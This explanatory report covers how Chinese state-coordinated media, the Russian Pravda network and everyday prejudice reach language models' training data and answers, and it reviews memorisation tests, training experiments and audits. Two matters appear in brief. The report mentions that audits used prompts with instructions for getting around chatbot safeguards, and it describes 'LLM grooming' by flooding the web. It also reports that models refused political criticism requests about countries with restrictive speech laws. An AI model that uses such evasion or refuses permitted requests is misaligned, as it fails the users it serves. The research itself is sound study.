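The Publicity Department of China's Communist Party sometimes writes news articles and orders newspapers to print them. In earlier work, some of the researchers identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably came from such scripts. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and shows users approved news. They call both kinds state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or curates, wherever it appears.

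They then looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl that contains about 189 million Chinese documents. To compare two documents, they broke each into overlapping sequences of five words and measured the overlap. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula is:

similarity = s / √(m × n)

Here m and n are the numbers of sequences in the two documents, and s is the number they share. The researchers counted a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. A news article with 400 sequences would match a web page with 1,600 if they shared 160, which is 40% of the article but only 10% of the page. Two research assistants read sample pairs just above the cut-off. One thought that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant thought this was true of 95%.

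About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate, so official wording is concentrated in the subjects the party controls most tightly.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked every state newspaper would still collect most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. A matching page is not necessarily propaganda, since a critical essay that quoted a party statement at length could also match. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the official articles, and the researchers think this is mainly because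 standard official phrasing has spread across the Chinese web.

The best-known figure from this study is that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers repeat it in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, and Princeton's school of public affairs repeats it too (Princeton SPIA, 2026). But the figure compares copies of official text on any website with pages from Wikipedia's own site, which made up 0.04% of the documents. When Waight and colleagues searched for the text of Wikipedia articles the same way they had searched for official text, 0.13% of the documents matched, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common. Neither ratio shows which source has more influence, because many developers give Wikipedia extra weight.

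### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic could have filtered this material out before training, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised any of it. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing less than 40% of the characters would turn one continuation into the other.

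Three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. They completed the ordinary phrases at the same or lower rates. A stricter limit of 20% cut the rates for official phrases by about half.

One objection is that official Chinese is so formulaic that a model could guess the endings. To check this, the researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million documents and calculated its entropy:

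H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of cases with a particular continuation, and the sum covers all continuations. H is zero if an opening always continues the same way and rises as the continuations become more varied. The median H was 0.84 for the official openings and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, many of which came from copyright notices and disclaimers. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes memorisation a more likely explanation.

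The test is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but weaker evidence about where they came from. Many of the phrases were slogans about "socialism with Chinese characteristics", which a model could also have learned from foreign reports or academic papers. The researchers therefore repeated the test with randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely printed scripted articles. The models reproduced some of these too, which suggests that their training data included whole articles. These tests don't measure how the articles affected the models' answers.

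In a later rerun, newer models completed far more of the phrases than the older models had. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers instructed only the newer models to continue the text directly, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether such text can change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

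- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar in subject, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, saving a version after every 6,400. They fine-tuned each version on the same set of mostly English instructions, then asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with that of a base model that had received only the fine-tuning, and to pick the one more favourable to China.

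After 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. With the full 64,000 examples, the copies gave these answers when asked whether China is an autocracy:

| Extra training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
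| General web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

Not every answer followed this order. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, the copy trained on general web pages answered yes and described a multi-party system, which China does not have. The copy trained on unscripted state news mentioned that candidates need government approval.

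The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative part of the experiment because both come from state-controlled newspapers and cover broadly similar subjects. The difference in their effects therefore can't be due simply to training on more Chinese or more news. However, the subject categories were broad, so the scripted articles may still have covered the party's leaders more often.

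The 80% figure is the share of comparisons in which the retrained model gave the more favorable answer, so a slightly more favorable answer counted as much as one that reversed the base model's position. GPT-4o also rated the answers one at a time, and the share that reflected well on China rose most after training on scripted news.

A referee for *Nature* objected that commercial models are trained on a far more varied mixture, in which government text is a small part. The researchers replied that its share is fairly large on sensitive political subjects, and that their model was fine-tuned after being trained on the news. But they agreed that the experiment can only show a plausible mechanism. It probably exaggerates the effect, because the training data included little other Chinese text to compete with the official version, and the news came near the end of training.

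The researchers found similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. The scripted news had a smaller effect when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. Fine-tuning can therefore hide some of what a model learned from state media, even when the instructions have nothing to do with politics.

The effect was strongest when the researchers asked questions in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, both of which share some written characters, and therefore some tokens, with Chinese. English answers also changed, but less. If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers about China should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

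### The same questions in Chinese and English

The researchers tested this prediction by asking GPT-3.5 questions such as whether a leader is a dictator or a court is corrupt. They asked each question in both languages, then translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which came from the Chinese question. On questions about China, the judges, nine research assistants fluent in Chinese, chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

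The result for other countries makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is simply more polite in Chinese. But that result is an average, and individual countries vary. In a larger test with six countries, several models also gave more favorable answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, which are both on friendly terms with China.

That larger test used 828 questions and language models as judges. For questions about China, the answers in Chinese were more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus, the larger model. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. In these two families, at least, the more capable model had the larger gap. Correcting for the judges' errors, using a sample that people had labelled, changed the results little.

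Real users may ask about China differently, so the fifth study used 822 requests mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. After a referee worried that these volunteers were unusual, the researchers added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese.

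Only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. In nearly half of a small sample of these, the user asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work. If users present this writing as their own, the slant could reach readers who have never used a chatbot.

### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries without a free press. The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Norway, Japan, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. This excludes languages such as English and Spanish, for which media from many countries contribute to the training data.

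The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions on each country, in English and in the country's own language. They compared the difference between the two sets of answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles. The less free the press, the more the answers in the local language favoured the government, its leaders and its institutions relative to the English answers. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models treated the government about the same in both languages, and the GPT models tended to be slightly more critical in the local language.

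Further checks make some other explanations less likely:

- **English as the standard:** comparing with Spanish instead gave similar results, and so did comparing with Chinese, except for Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **Languages that sound more positive in general:** when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, the pattern mostly disappeared. Languages of countries with little press freedom were somewhat kinder to China, however.
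- **The choice of index:** several other measures of media freedom gave similar results. The link was weaker for a government's technical ability to censor the internet, which is low in some countries with limited press freedom, such as Haiti.

The result is still a correlation, and countries without a free press also differ from the others in wealth, in how dangerous it is to criticise the government, and perhaps in how people usually write about their leaders. Only six of the 37 countries fell into the lowest category of press freedom, so the pattern depends heavily on a few languages.

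Most of these models were out of use by the time the paper came out, so the researchers repeated the comparison on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on their website, reports the same relationship with press freedom. For most of the new models, they averaged the verdicts of six judges from different developers, so the result depends less on one company's idea of what counts as favourable.

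In the rerun, they also left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language, which they had not done in the paper. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6%. If DeepSeek is most likely to refuse the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers give an incomplete picture of the model. The rerun addresses the complaint that the paper tested only old models, but the same team ran it using much the same method.

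### Other explanations for the language gap

People often think better of their own country than foreigners do, so Chinese text might favour China even if the state left writers alone. The comparison across countries is the best evidence that national pride does not explain the whole gap. If it did, answers in Norwegian should be about as favourable to Norway as answers in Turkmen are to Turkmenistan. Pride may still explain part of the gap. In the training experiment, even general Chinese web pages made the model more favourable to China, and the researchers cannot tell how much of that came from ordinary opinion and how much from writers who had absorbed official language or feared the censors.

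The referee also argued that a language gap was to be expected, since models reflect their training data, and pointed to earlier studies that had found political differences between languages. Waight and colleagues replied that the gap could easily have disappeared, because a model uses many of the same weights for every language and safety training in one language often carries over to others. They described their contribution as measuring how much of the influence survives.

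Later training could also create a language gap on its own. A developer might do more to make a model balanced in English than in Turkmen, or a model might learn to adapt its answers to the likely reader. These explanations are hard to rule out without access to the companies' data. Training a large commercial model twice from scratch, once with state-coordinated media and once without, would settle the question, but it is too expensive for academics.

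Some evidence suggests that models adjust to the laws of the country they are asked about. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a *Fortune* article, that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for political criticism, such as protest flyers. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in most of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia.

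A model could behave like this without having read any state media if it had learned about the laws and been over-trained to be cautious. Two of the models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

Governments can also influence models with useful information, through the same process that spreads propaganda. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities affect what models say, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country.

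### Criticism that is missing

Censorship changes a corpus by removing text as well as by adding it. Suppose 50 web pages praise a leader and 50 criticise the same leader. If censors delete 40 of the critical pages, 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%, are favourable. To reach the same share without deleting anything, the government would have to publish another 200 pages of praise. A model trained on either corpus will tend to produce praise.

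*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, a 2021 paper by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, compared Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, with Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Yang and Roberts used each to train word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them. The two sets linked concepts such as democracy and freedom with different adjectives. Developers were already using embeddings like these in other programs, such as news classifiers.

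Missing text is much harder to study than added text. A search for copied passages, like the one in CulturaX, cannot find an article that a censor deleted or that a journalist was afraid to write. The experiment with Llama tested only the effect of adding articles. Deleting all state-coordinated media from a corpus would not balance it, because the suppressed criticism would still be missing. Developers would also need to add uncensored writing in the same language, such as articles from news organisations run by exiles.

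Training data can also lack independent journalism from countries with a free press. Many newspapers put their articles behind paywalls, and some, including the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work. State media need less revenue from readers and usually make their articles free to read, so crawlers can collect official accounts more easily than independent ones.

### Influence through text and control of a developer

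DeepSeek is a Chinese company and, unlike the American companies in these studies, has to follow the Chinese government's rules on what its models may say. Waight and colleagues compared its R1 model with GPT-4o and found R1's answers more favourable to China 99% of the time, whether they asked in Chinese or in English.

Comparing languages can miss this kind of control. If a model praises the Chinese government equally in both languages, the gap between them is zero. *Cross-Model Audit*, also from the project's website, therefore ranks nine newer models against each other. It treats each model in each language as a separate competitor, 18 in all, and uses a Bradley–Terry model, a method of turning the results of paired contests into a single scale:

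P(A is judged more favourable than B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the scores of the two competitors. If A's score is three times B's, A should win 75% of their comparisons. On this scale, a model can score highly in both languages with little difference between them, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does on questions about China.

A high score in both languages suggests that the developer shaped the model's answers directly. It isn't proof, because Chinese developers may also train on more Chinese text. Someone who chooses an American model over DeepSeek avoids the rules that apply to DeepSeek, but the American model may still have learned from the same official articles.

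In Good Authority, the researchers say they have no evidence that governments tried to influence language models in the past. The scripted articles in their collection date from 2012 to 2022 and were almost certainly written for Chinese newspaper readers. Now that governments know such text can reach chatbots, they have a reason to publish more of it, in more languages, and to keep it free to read.

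## Has the Pravda network reached training data, or only search results?

Chatbots have repeatedly found and cited articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites whose operators may be publishing for machines rather than people. Common Crawl holds tens of thousands of the network's pages, so developers may have trained models on them. But nobody has yet measured an effect of those pages on a trained model.

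The network is named after the Russian word for "truth". Its sites copy posts from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, and translate many of them automatically. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites still publish around 18,000 articles a day, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network.

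Estimates of the network's size vary because the operators often move sites and redirect old addresses to new ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted about 150 domains in early 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted 97 distinct sites behind 182 addresses.

The best-known figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project sampled ten sites for 48 hours each in early 2025 and scaled up to 97 sites and a full year. More than half of the 2,134 articles in the sample came from one Serbian-language site. The project warned that its estimate was probably too low, because the site aimed at the United States had by itself published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

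CheckFirst has since collected articles from the archives of every site. Its totals imply that the network published only about 3 million articles from June 2023 to the end of 2024, but 6.8 million in 2025. The commonly cited figure is therefore probably too high for 2024 and far too low for 2025.

### Are machines the intended readers?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience was automated, and called the technique LLM grooming. Its main evidence was that the sites attracted very few human visitors and seemed badly designed for them. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and some translations were so poor that "BRICS" became "BRIKS".

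But the operators had optimised the sites for search engines and posted the same articles at many web addresses. The project also noted that they had set up the network in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

This evidence is indirect. A contractor paid by the article might build the same kind of sites without caring who read them, and search optimisation can attract people as well as crawlers. The timing is weak evidence too, because NewsGuard dates the network's launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The American Sunlight Project suggests two other motives, which could apply at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites pick up their material, or make a story more believable by making sure people see it in several places.

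Some Russian propagandists have thought of influencing AI. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard quotes the speech in its report on the network, but gives no evidence that Dougan runs the sites.

### Why two audits reached different results

In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a NewsGuard audit published in March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request intended to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers,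 refuted it in 48% and gave no useful answer in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. Seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

The two teams scored answers differently. NewsGuard's count of misinformation included answers that repeated a claim with only "a caveat urging caution", according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the report (2025). Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. For example, Donald Trump's app, Truth Social, was never available in Ukraine. If a chatbot said that Ukraine had reportedly banned the app but warned that this was unconfirmed, NewsGuard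 would count the answer as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues would not count it as supporting disinformation.

Their prompts also differed. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or tried to elicit it. Alyukov and colleagues adapted five prompts from NewsGuard, wrote three about widely debunked claims and based five on obscure details in Pravda articles. They also complained that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, so outsiders cannot work out how often a neutral question led to a false answer.

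The lower figure also has weaknesses. The 416 answers came from only 52 combinations of prompt and chatbot, and chatbots other than Gemini rarely changed their answers when a prompt was repeated. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a claim. Before the test, the companies also had seven weeks to respond to the publicity around NewsGuard's audit.

A newer test shows how much results can depend on how the same answers are scored. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers.

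| What counts as a failure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% | 71% |
| Presenting the claim as true | About 20% | About 34% |

These rates are high partly because GDI chose subjects on which the models were likely to fail. The answers also varied when the question was repeated. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, some answers said there was no evidence of this and others stated it as fact.

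A larger study by the British think tank Demos covered claims from another Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin created and the EU has sanctioned. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims. Another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. The failure rate was therefore about 17%, or 48% if answers that didn't mention the origin count as failures.

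### Data voids or grooming?

In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from narrow prompts. Of these answers, 14 came from prompts adapted from NewsGuard and 20 from obscure prompts the researchers wrote themselves. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have led to citations across all kinds of prompts, so data voids, where few reliable sources cover a topic, are a better explanation.

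The two explanations are compatible, however. A network that republishes almost everything from Russian state media will fill some data voids without targeting them, and a chatbot that finds no other pages may use the network's. The study makes it less likely that the network has overwhelmed subjects that already have plenty of reliable coverage. It provides little evidence about training, because a citation shows only what a search tool found.

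NewsGuard's audit was also mainly about retrieval. Its opening sentence refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had entered training data. NewsGuard may have encouraged this reading by also warning about saturating training data. In one test, a chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly burning an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, so the chatbot had almost certainly looked the article up.

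The audit also cannot show how many of the false answers depended on the network. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, and some of those answers refuted the claim, so at least about 95 of the roughly 150 false answers had no such link. Many of these may have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources, but others could have drawn on the state media and Telegram channels that the network copies. NewsGuard had found almost the same rate of false answers, 32%, in a 2024 audit of claims spread by Dougan's fake local news sites. The later result may therefore reflect how chatbots handled Russian false claims in general.

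### Which sources do chatbots cite?

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, counted the sources that chatbots cited, which avoided the problem of scoring their answers. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), its researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan. Every question ended with "Cite your sources."

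The study found that 57% of answers cited state-aligned media, but this category is much broader than Russian propaganda. FDD's own experts decided which outlets belonged in it, and the most cited was Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds. Pravda sites or TASS, a Russian state news agency, were cited for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. When the researchers asked for the latest casualty figures in the war, Claude cited Pravda. They found no Pravda site in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search for the same question.

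A cited article may have had little influence on the answer, and FDD found that answers were often more moderate than the articles they linked to. When FDD used the companies' programming interfaces instead of the normal chat pages, the models cited Pravda about a fifth as often. FDD could not explain the difference and says the underlying models may have differed slightly. But if they were much the same, the search tools and settings around a model have a large effect on how often users see Pravda links.

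Blocking the sites removes their links from search results but does not necessarily remove their claims from the answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

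One likely reason is that the same claims are available elsewhere. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found that a blocklist missed most of the search results supporting Russian propaganda, because such material also appears on mainstream sites.

### Pravda links on Wikipedia

The network could also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). Nearly four-fifths of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in the English edition.

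The links most often led to crimea-news.com, an early site in the network, rather than to the newer sites with Pravda in their names. Many of the articles were biographies or chronologies of the war, and editors may have used the sites as convenient sources for local news. DFRLab interprets the pattern as a strategic effort to shape the historical record, but a count of links does not show who added them or why.

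A link also does not put the linked page into a corpus. A developer who trains on Wikipedia gets the sentence an editor wrote, which may be accurate even if its source is poor. Ukrainian articles, for example, cited the network's sites in accounts of Russian military losses. To show that Wikipedia had carried propaganda into training data, researchers would have to check the sentences that rely on these links.

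### What is in Common Crawl?

The best evidence on training data comes from DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. The English site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy for a crawler to find.

Common Crawl has still collected only a small part of the network. By October 2026, CheckFirst had counted 2.4 million articles on the English-language site alone. The archive also contains far more material from the outlets that the network copies. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a filtered corpus built from Common Crawl, and found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media. That is about 200 times the number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl, although the count includes repeated copies of the same page from different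 crawls. The Pravda pages would also have to pass a developer's filters to reach a corpus like FineWeb.

The Pravda pages may add little to what the training data of English-language models already contains. They could still matter if a developer blocks Russian state media but overlooks the network's copies. Automatic translations could have a larger effect in languages with little text online, as DFRLab expects, but DFRLab's count covered only English.

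The timing also limits which models the pages could have affected. Dolma 3's web crawl ends in 2024, when Common Crawl was only beginning to collect pages from the English site in large numbers. A corpus with a cutoff in late 2025 could contain many more of them.

### What Llama reproduced

DFRLab then looked for propaganda in a trained model. It used a memorisation test like the one that Waight and colleagues ran on official Chinese phrases. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 405B Base, an unusually large model from Meta that anyone can download and that has had no chatbot training. Its knowledge stops in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so they could not use it to test the network properly. They tried other propaganda instead:

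| Material | What Common Crawl held | Did Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, on supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A news site run by Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Web pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms | Pages without their article text | No |
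| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on Glassbridge sites | The full text | Yes, almost word for word |

The Glassbridge pages were empty because they load their articles with scripts, which Common Crawl does not run. This accidentally kept most of the sites' propaganda out of the crawl. The press releases did not depend on scripts.

When a model reproduces a long, specific text, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data, but it doesn't show which site the text came from. Other sites may have republished the RT article, and the press release also went out through the commercial service PR Newswire. The test doesn't show that Llama would present the story about the laboratories as true either, since it could predict RT's next words and still answer a direct question correctly.

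The negative result for Doppelganger is harder to interpret. Meta may have filtered out the site, or the model may have trained on its pages too few times to memorise them. A model can also learn a claim without being able to recite the article that contained it.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. Its evidence supports this only to the extent that the text of the RT article was in the data, and it has no comparable result for Pravda. It also cites the 250-document result, but that applies to simple backdoors rather than contested claims about a war.

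### How researchers could measure an effect

A developer could measure the effect of the Pravda pages by training two otherwise identical models, one with the pages and one without. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing the network's sites from the web data for a model covering 34 European languages. The developers trained no unfiltered version for comparison and had not formally tested the model for bias, so it is unclear whether the removal made a difference.

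Comparing existing models takes fewer resources but can mislead. Kamińska and Klynina (*Friend or Foe?*, 2026) tested downloadable models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian against Russian disinformation. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted it least when used in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly. They attribute this to the mix of training text, the languages covered and the format of the prompts. Any of these factors could be mistaken for an effect of Pravda.

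A more direct test would use false claims that appeared only on the network's sites, or on those sites and the sources they copied. Researchers would turn off web search and question models trained before and after the claims appeared. They would also need similar false claims that nobody had published, because a newer model might accept both kinds more readily for unrelated reasons. If the newer model accepted only the published claims more often, that would suggest they had reached its training data. To separate the network's influence from that of RT or Telegram, researchers would still need to train a model on data without the Pravda copies.

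## How do models pick up prejudice that nobody planted?

A language model learns which words tend to appear together, and people's prejudices affect which words they put together. The model can learn a prejudice from ordinary pages that call doctors "he" and nurses "she", even if nobody states it.

### How neighbouring words become associations

The process is easiest to see in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Suppose that in a tiny corpus, "he" appears three times near "hospital" and four times near "bridge", while "she" appears four times near "hospital" and three times near "bridge". "Nurse" appears once, near "hospital", and "engineer" once, near "bridge". With the "hospital" count first, the vectors are (3, 4) for "he", (4, 3) for "she", (1, 0) for "nurse" and (0, 1) for "engineer".

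The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For "engineer" and "he" it is 4/5, or 0.8, and for "engineer" and "she" it is 3/5, or 0.6. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan define the association of a word w with two sets of words, A and B, as:

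s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If A contains only "he" and B only "she", "engineer" scores +0.2 and "nurse" −0.2. "Engineer" never appears near "he" in this corpus, but the two words are associated because both appear near "bridge".

Caliskan and colleagues applied the score to a ready-made embedding built from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl, with 300 numbers for each word. They compared the results with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair ideas such as "flower" and "pleasant". To compare two groups of words, X and Y, they calculated an effect size:

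d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both groups

By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

| Association | Effect in people | Effect in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with careers, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

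The embedding reproduced every bias the researchers tested, although the two columns are not directly comparable because one describes people and the other describes words. The embedding learned the racial prejudice in the same way as the harmless preference for flowers.

### When large models learn the associations

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, looked for the same process in language models by testing more than 780 saved versions from different points in training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent, and recorded which one each model found more probable. They then measured how strongly the corpus links the words, using pointwise mutual information:

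PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. The result is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often.

Models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the corpus linked its words more strongly. This correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first few thousand steps. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model from Ai2, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic English. Later training changed it only slightly.

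No single source of text seems to be responsible. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different mixtures, leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Chance also affects how biased a model is. Ten models that differed only in their random starting settings had similar overall scores, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

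### Do models copy the skew or amplify it?

A model could reproduce the skew in its corpus or strengthen it. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) measured both the corpus and the output in *How Far Can Bias Go?* to find out which happens. They sampled 100,000 documents from the original Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. They then had OLMo 7B, which was trained on Dolma, continue openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and counted the male and female words in its text.

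Their skew score is the distance from an even split, so an occupation with 75% male words scores 0.25. They also tested a version of the model fine-tuned on example answers and another that had preference training as well.

| Occupations | Corpus | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
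| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model amplified the skew from the equivalent of 75:25 in the corpus to 85:15 in its output. The true increase may be smaller, because the researchers discarded responses that mixed male and female words. Thaler and colleagues found that the method of picking words from the model's probabilities made little difference.

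After preference training, the average skew was the same as in the corpus, but the model now over-represented women in most occupations. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar change in a 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. They asked it for stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying gender. The odds that the character was a woman rose at each stage of later training, reaching 3.14 times the base model's. If the base model made a character a woman half the time, the final model would do so 76% of the time.

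By the end of training, the model made characters women more often than in US employment figures, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Yet carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. Later training had raised the number of women across occupations but left the stereotypes about which jobs they do. This helps explain why these stories changed a lot while Yahia and colleagues found only small changes, since their test compared a stereotype with its opposite.

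Some researchers argue that models create much of their bias themselves. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) reports that 65.6% of the associations it examined in ClinicalBERT, a medical model, contradicted the model's training text. However, ClinicalBERT's developers built it by training an existing general model on hospital notes, so some of those associations may come from the general model's training data. A clearer case is that language models prefer text written by language models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) gives this preference as an example of a bias that is unlikely to come from the training data.

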